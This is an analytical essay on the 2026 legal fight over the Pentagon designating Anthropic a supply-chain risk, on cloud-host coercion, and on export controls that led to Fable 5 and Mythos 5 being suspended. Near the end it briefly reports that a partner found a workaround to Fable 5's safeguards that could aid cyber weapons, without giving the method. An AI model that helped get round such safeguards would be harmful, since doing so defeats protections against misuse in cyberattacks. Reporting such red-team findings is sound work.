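American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users with fewer restrictions than the commercial version. The models' usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

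The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for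 AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and an order to military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

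The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The dispute had gone through most of the steps from a contract term to exclusion in about five months.

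### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, contains a power Congress created because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The details below of its wording and procedure come from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

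| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Result to guard against | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
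| Technology covered | The Pentagon's national security systems and items bought for them | Covered information technology used by an agency |
| Required written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; an agency head may delay it in an emergency |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Trial court set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court upheld the designation, 25 September 2026 |

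Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the California case. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March, temporarily blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The exceptions were a claim that the President's directive violated the separation of powers, and claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

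Lin held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires "an adversary" who engages in sabotage or subversion. According to the National Law Review's summary, she concluded that the definition does not cover a company enforcing contractual limits in good faith. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of backdoors and said the company might disable its model during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim about access. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model, that a new model had to replace the old one entirely, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before use. The record did not show which less intrusive measures officials had considered.

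Lin also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. She held that the three actions together violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government should have given the company a hearing first. Michael had written that the risk increased partly because Anthropic had become hostile "through the press". On 4 March, after the formal designation, he had emailed Amodei about a draft contract that "we are very close here". Lin found that email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

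In the appeals court, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the section 4713 designation. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the two judges read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a developer manipulates its model's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that whether the statute applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

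Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Since "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she would have limited it to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. She also relied on the statute's history, and warned that on the majority's reading any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product.

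The majority has a good argument based on the differences between the statutes. When Congress replaces "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", a court has reason to think it meant to cover more people and more conduct. Henderson's reading leaves less of the statute redundant. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate change to how a product works, Congress had no need to mention the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words point to a narrower set of threats.

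The broad reading also covers much normal business. The National Law Review points out that a company that can cut off an online service for non-payment could "deny" the government access to it, and one that can send software updates could "manipulate" the software. The statute requires a written finding, but this requirement did little to limit the power in this case because the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

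The courts reached opposite results on the statutes because the statutes are worded differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and accepted that section 3252's words more clearly suggest hostile intent. That difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court found no causal connection between that criticism and the exclusion. This may be partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered a formal designation, as well as a presidential directive and a boycott order that both attacked the company's politics. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. But the actions arose from the same dispute, and the two courts understood its cause differently.

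### Why the Pentagon excluded Claude

The government's argument starts from who should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war should rest with officials accountable to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, and the government's argument is that commanders cannot rely on a tool in their plans on those terms.

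An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. The D.C. Circuit found that this left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed, and that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Testing may not settle such doubts, because nobody can fully predict a large model's behaviour from its design. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Ending Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude in other contractors' products, whereas section 4713 allows an agency to bar its use in subcontracts.

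Anthropic responds to the point about control by arguing that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government's lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability is a reason for caution about all of them. One of the refusals the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

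The government's other actions weaken its claim of danger. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same model that he then excluded as a risk, and Claude stayed in service during the six-month phase-out. In April, federal agencies were discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's next model, for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Henderson called the exclusion "just a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

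The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying from any supplier that rejected the "all lawful uses" term, even one that never spoke about it in public, because the January order applied to every AI contract. The appeals court noted that the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. This supports the majority's view that the failed negotiation caused the break. It is less clear that the Pentagon would have designated a quiet supplier a supply-chain risk, excluding it from other companies' defence work, when it could simply have let the contract end. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the designation and for the even broader order to contractors.

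The financial effect has been smaller than Anthropic feared. In March it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The majority noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion by September. The company has kept both limits, so exclusion from Pentagon work alone was evidently not enough to make a developer of that size change its terms, though it might be enough for a smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors. The effect of the order to cut all commercial ties remains largely untested, because Lin blocked it within a month.

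### The designation still in force

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to have either the same panel or all of the court's active judges rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, and that Hegseth bypassed the requirement to give notice and hear the supplier first. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The majority treated procedural failures as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The argument about notice matters beyond this case because an agency could use the same reasoning whenever an official has made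 up his mind in advance.

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts rarely grant such requests, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling make this request stronger than most. In California, Lin's permanent injunction remained in place in October with no further action in the case, according to the National Law Review.

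While the appeals court's ruling stands, contractors have to comply with the section 4713 designation, which applies to Pentagon work and does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Standard clauses 52.204-29 and 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, apply such exclusions to individual contracts and subcontracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a company whose contract includes these clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products for government work, even indirectly, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon directs it to.

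The prohibition covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. The National Law Review gives the example of company-wide accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude and that the staff doing the government work also use. Contractors have also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and some may drop them entirely. The developer can therefore lose ordinary business even when an exclusion is narrowly worded. The rules under section 3252 set a clearer limit because they don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract.

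### Terms for all federal AI contracts

The demand that Anthropic refused may spread beyond the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, had a draft contract clause that would require AI suppliers to make their systems available "for any lawful government purpose". The clause would apply even to uses that a supplier objects to or has designed its system to prevent, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards*, which relies on draft text obtained by the Lever, an investigative news site. The clause would bind suppliers only after the agency adopted it and put it into contracts, and the article does not show that this has happened.

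If adopted in that form, the clause would go further than a ban on contractual limits like Anthropic's two, because it would apply to refusals that come from training. A supplier can remove a contractual limit without changing the model, but to remove a trained refusal it would have to retrain the model or build a version for government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A company that could afford only one version would have to choose between federal sales and a safeguard that protects all its customers.

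President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased" AI principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025), agencies must put these principles into new and existing contracts after the White House budget office issues guidance, and a supplier whose model fails to comply must pay "decommissioning costs". The budget office issued the guidance in December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

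In the order's opening section, Trump distinguished buying from regulating. He accepted that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace, but claimed that as a buyer it has an obligation not to procure models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A buyer can easily defend requiring truthful answers on government work. Ideological neutrality is harder to test, so a supplier cannot be sure in advance that its model complies. If failure is expensive, the supplier has a reason to adjust the model's answers on contested subjects for all users.

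None of these federal terms restricts capabilities. The Pentagon and the General Services Administration asked for fewer refusals, and the rules on bias concern the content of answers. An agency can also use its contracts to demand more capability, such as by buying only models that reach a minimum score in programming. A statute that forbids a government to "restrict" AI would probably not cover such terms, even though they too can change a product sold to everyone.

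A government that wanted less capable models could still use the same powers. The majority read section 4713 to mean that a developer "manipulates" its model by training it, regardless of motive. A future defence secretary who considered a model too good at hacking could try to exclude it by arguing that its training created a risk of disruption to the Pentagon's systems. He would need the same written findings that Hegseth made, and a court might defer to them too. The exclusion would cover only Pentagon work, so a developer with enough other customers could keep selling the model unchanged.

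## Pressure on cloud providers

A developer that loses the Pentagon's business can still sell to other customers, but it needs data centres to serve them, and most developers rent theirs. An official who wants a model off the market may therefore achieve more by pressuring its cloud provider than its developer.

### Why a host has less reason to resist

In the United States, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and a few specialist firms rent out most of the computing capacity that a frontier model needs. The first four also share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which the department awarded in December 2022 with a ceiling of $9 billion. Each therefore has government business that an official could threaten.

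A cloud provider can also act quickly, because its contracts commonly let it suspend an account that breaks its terms of use without going to court first. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler over violent posts. Parler was largely offline for about a month, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Amazon presented the suspension as its own decision, but a provider could use the same contract terms to satisfy an official.

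A cloud provider usually loses much less than the developer when it closes the developer's account. Suppose a provider earns $60 million a year in profit from a small developer and $400 million from public contracts. If it believes that refusing an official's request to drop the developer carries a 20% chance of losing those contracts, refusing costs it $80 million on average, while complying costs at most $60 million. The provider would drop the developer, even though this might put the developer out of business. Complying costs even less when chips are scarce, because the provider can rent the same machines to another customer.

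Cloud providers have more to lose by dropping the largest developers. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are worth many times the Pentagon's cloud contract. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its California lawsuit, according to AP (2026). Pressure on hosts is probably more effective against a small developer or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), because a host may earn little from either and have no stake in the developer.

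### Customer checks and limits on remote access

Governments also impose formal duties on cloud companies, such as identifying customers, reporting certain uses and refusing access to some users. Unlike a private warning, a formal duty usually applies to every company in the same position, and its text is published, so a company that objects can read exactly what it requires.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could have barred particular foreign customers or countries from opening accounts, or set conditions on their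 use. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

Export controls barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on those chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not specify whether this included renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had previously advised that a company providing computing capacity was outside the rules because it shipped nothing to the customer.

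The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap in its controls on remote access to chips in stages. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and model weights. It also warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must list intended remote users from China and seven other places, and verify the cloud company's customer checks and its limits on transferring model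 weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 19 November as the expected date of publication, when the rule would take effect. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also needs a licence if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries.

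The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, 750 of them would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. The rule therefore covers much less computing power than the laws on frontier models do.

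BIS wrote the rule to prevent several kinds of evasion. Linked data centres that share work count as one. A foreign data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts using them for a restricted customer, even if another company imported them. The rule also covers unrestricted customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve restricted customers on a significant scale have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content.

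The agency's authority for some of this is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. Its earlier advice makes that reading hard to accept, and a cloud company that relied on the advice may face penalties for contracts it thought were lawful.

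The November rule restricts the AI capabilities of Chinese developers, and BIS is open about that purpose. It has little direct effect on an American developer that trains its models in the United States, because the licence requirement applies to hardware sent abroad. But the rule also gives officials something closer to a private warning, a letter from BIS telling an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items because they might end up in a restricted data centre. The letter is a formal act under a published rule, so the company can identify the power behind it, but a cloud customer who loses service may never see it.

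### When persuasion becomes coercion

An official may try to persuade a company to stop dealing with someone, but may not threaten the company in order to suppress that person's speech. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent a distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done, and the distributor withdrew the books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices. It also let the publishers sue, although the commission had sent the notices to the distributor.

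*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) applied the same principle to payment companies. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued the advertising site Craigslist over its adult advertisements and lost. He later wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a similar site. He asked them to stop processing its payments and cited the federal money-laundering law. Both companies cut Backpage off within days. The federal appeals court in Chicago ordered Dart to stop, although he had no regulatory power over the card companies. Visa said that it had not felt threatened, but the court gave this little weight because a company has reason not to admit that it gave in. Dart's case also resembles that of a state that has failed to restrict AI directly, because he turned to intermediaries after his lawsuit against Craigslist had failed.

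In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who had power over the insurer Lloyd's as New York's insurance regulator, told the company she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if true, this was unlawful coercion. A court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It may consider the official's authority and tone, any mention of consequences, and whether the company felt threatened, but no single factor is decisive. In 2025, a lower court held that Vullo was still immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

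Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Vullo* in the Anthropic case. The government had argued that a dispute over contract terms did not involve speech, but she answered that officials can suppress speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made it harder to sue officials for pressing private companies to restrict speech. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and they asked for an order to stop future pressure. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing because they had not shown that a particular official's pressure was likely to cause a particular platform to restrict their posts again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such material and had begun to do so before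 much of the contact with officials. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

A cloud company that drops a customer after government pressure can say that the customer broke its terms of service. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, about a day after Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff had asked the company about it. Lieberman welcomed the decision. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had caused it and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. The timing suggests that the inquiry influenced the decision, but Amazon's explanation was also plausible, and WikiLeaks would have needed evidence from inside the company to disprove it.

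### A call about one model

Suppose a senior official in a state's technology department calls the head of public-sector sales at a cloud company. The company hosts an AI model that is unusually good at finding software security flaws. The official says the governor's office is worried about the model and hopes the state's partners will think carefully about what they host. He adds that the company's $400 million contract is due for renewal in the spring. Two weeks later, the company suspends the model developer's account, citing a clause about security risks.

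| Factor in *Vullo* | What happened | Evidence of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official helps to decide whether the state renews the contract | Strong |
| Words and tone | He is polite and gives no order | Weak on its own |
| Consequences | He mentions the renewal in the same call | Strong, because the subject had no other reason to come up |
| The company's reaction | A manager writes that the company cannot risk the contract over one customer | Strong, if the developer can obtain the message |

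A court would probably see this as a threat. If the official had not mentioned the renewal and had no role in the contract, the call would look more like persuasion, though Dart's letter shows that an official can coerce a company without direct power over it.

The developer would still have to show that the official meant to suppress speech, because these cases apply the First Amendment. An official who objected to a model's political answers would plainly be concerned with what it says, but the official in this example objects to what the model can do, and courts have not settled whether running a model is protected speech. The developer could argue that the model's written explanations of security flaws are speech. The state would answer that it would have the same concern about a tool that exploited the flaws without explaining them. The developer would have a much better case if the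 official had complained about the developer's public campaign against a state bill, because that campaign is protected speech whether or not running the model is.

Causation would be easier to prove than in *Murthy*, because the developer could point to one call, one company and one suspension. The developer would still need to show that the host had not made the decision independently. If the host had started a security review a month before the call, or had suspended other customers with similar models, the state could argue that the host would have suspended the account anyway. If the host kept serving an equally capable model from a developer the official had not mentioned, the security clause would look like an excuse.

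A developer that wins in court may still not regain access to its cloud computing. A court can order the official to stop making threats and to tell the host that it is free to decide, as the appeals court did with Dart and the card companies, but that doesn't oblige the host to reopen the account. The host may still refuse because its government contract comes up for renewal again in a few years.

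### The order to end "any commercial activity"

In a public post on 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth told every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Taken literally, this meant that Amazon and Google had to give up either their military business or their dealings with Anthropic as its hosts, resellers and investors. Pressure on a single host could have left Anthropic free to move to another, but this order also covered Microsoft and Oracle, because they supply the Pentagon too.

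The post caused confusion well beyond defence work. Judge Lin's opinion of 26 March, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, records that trade associations did not know whether their members could still host Claude for commercial customers with no connection to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. Three nearly completed deals, worth more than $180 million in total, fell through. The President's directive and the formal supply-chain-risk designation came within days of the post, so these losses can't be attributed to the post alone.

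At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that the ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He knew of no statute that authorised it, and he said the Pentagon did not intend to end contracts with companies merely because they had separate dealings with Anthropic. When asked why Hegseth had announced the ban, he replied, "I don't know." But the government refused to agree to a court order against the ban, saying it was still assessing the situation and would act as needed. Cloud companies therefore could not safely assume that the threat had gone.

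Two days later, Lin issued a temporary injunction in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that barred the Pentagon from enforcing the post or issuing instructions to carry it out. The injunction also suspended the post's effective date and required the government to certify that it had complied.

In her August judgment, Lin ruled that the ban was unlawful. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. Lin replied that if this made an order immune from review, courts could never set aside an order that went beyond an official's powers. She treated the post as a final decision because it came from the Secretary and demanded immediate compliance. The Pentagon could also have enforced it by quietly refusing future contracts to companies that ignored it. She compared the post to an Environmental Protection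 Agency press release that a court had reviewed as a binding rule in an earlier case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also refused a seven-day delay of her judgment.

The ruling depended partly on whether the government was acting as a buyer or a regulator. Courts apply a more lenient test when the government responds to a contractor's speech through its own contracts. Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had used its power over private companies generally. According to Lawfare's live account, the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing on the final judgment that an across-the-board ban would be moving "more into regulatory framework". The September appeals ruling upheld the separate, narrower exclusion from Pentagon work and did not revive the wider ban.

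Because Hegseth had published the demand under his own name, Anthropic could prove its case without a supplier's testimony about a private conversation. It could also challenge the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies but not to state officials, without first proving that running Claude is speech.

### The White House proposal on coercion

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar the federal government from coercing technology providers, including AI providers, into banning, requiring or altering content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also recommended giving Americans an effective way to seek redress when a federal agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information the platform provides. The same plan asked Congress to displace some state AI laws.

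"Technology providers" is broad enough to include a cloud company, so the proposal could cover pressure on a host as well as on a developer. But it would bind only the federal government, so it would not apply to the state official in the invented call. The developer would have to rely on the Constitution or state law.

The recommendation leaves Congress to design the remedy. It does not specify whether the developer, the host or an ordinary user could sue, what they would have to prove, or whether they could recover money. Congress could make it easier to sue, but it could not remove the constitutional requirement, applied in *Murthy*, that plaintiffs show an injury caused by the government. Congress could help plaintiffs meet that requirement by making agencies record their contacts with AI and cloud companies.

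The proposal's main weakness as a protection for AI capabilities is that it concerns content. It would cover an agency that pressed a host to drop a model because of its answers about an election, but probably not one that did so because the model was too good at hacking. The second agency would be objecting to an ability, and for reasons of security rather than ideology. A demand that the developer train the model to refuse requests for attack code comes closer to being covered, since it would change what the model writes, but the motive would still not be partisan.

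Hegseth's post would also be difficult to classify. He accused Anthropic of putting ideology above American lives, but he wanted it to give up contractual limits on how the military used Claude, not to change Claude's political answers. The President's order on "woke AI" is a further problem because it uses federal contracts to influence models' answers. The new law might restrict that order if it covered contract terms, but if it exempted them, an agency could still tell a cloud company that its contract renewal depended on which models it hosted.

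## Export licences and requests to delay a release

Officials can also restrict a model by dealing only with its developer. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when its licence requirement for foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the White House's request. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen Commerce restrict a competitor's models.

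### How an export control restricts a model at home

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as goods. The "deemed exports" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, but students and engineers on temporary visas generally do. For example, a company can export a controlled design file to India by letting a researcher from India open it in a California office.

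Companies normally learn which items need a licence from published rules. BIS can instead impose the requirement by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without a proposed rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader restriction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that a letter doesn't need their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

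A licence requirement for foreign nationals becomes a general ban if the company cannot tell which of its users are foreign. An online service may know a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that business customers make the problem harder because they build models into their own software, where a foreign employee may use a model without the developer knowing. If a service had a million foreign users, a citizenship check that missed only 1% of them would still leave 10,000 unlicensed users.

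How much an export restriction affects Americans depends partly on how the developer has built its service. A developer that already had a reliable way to check which users are American could keep serving them, but few companies have had reason to build one. Building one would make later restrictions on foreigners easier to impose, because officials would no longer have to worry about cutting off domestic customers.

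### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic launched the two models, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against its use for hacking or sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

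At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop every foreign national from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the Miami Herald, the letter mentioned "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no dependable way to check nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

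The government's reason was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the workaround, and that it could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was Amazon, Anthropic's cloud host and investor. Sacks also said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Kessler later told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

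Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but disputed its importance. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some from competitors, could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The company argued that such a narrow finding could not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

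Commerce published no evidence, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to downplay the problem, so outsiders cannot fully judge who was right. The government reportedly did not plan to put export controls on other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were gravely dangerous. Just Security notes that some observers suspected Commerce of singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the letter. But a flaw in one product's safeguards can justify action against that product alone.

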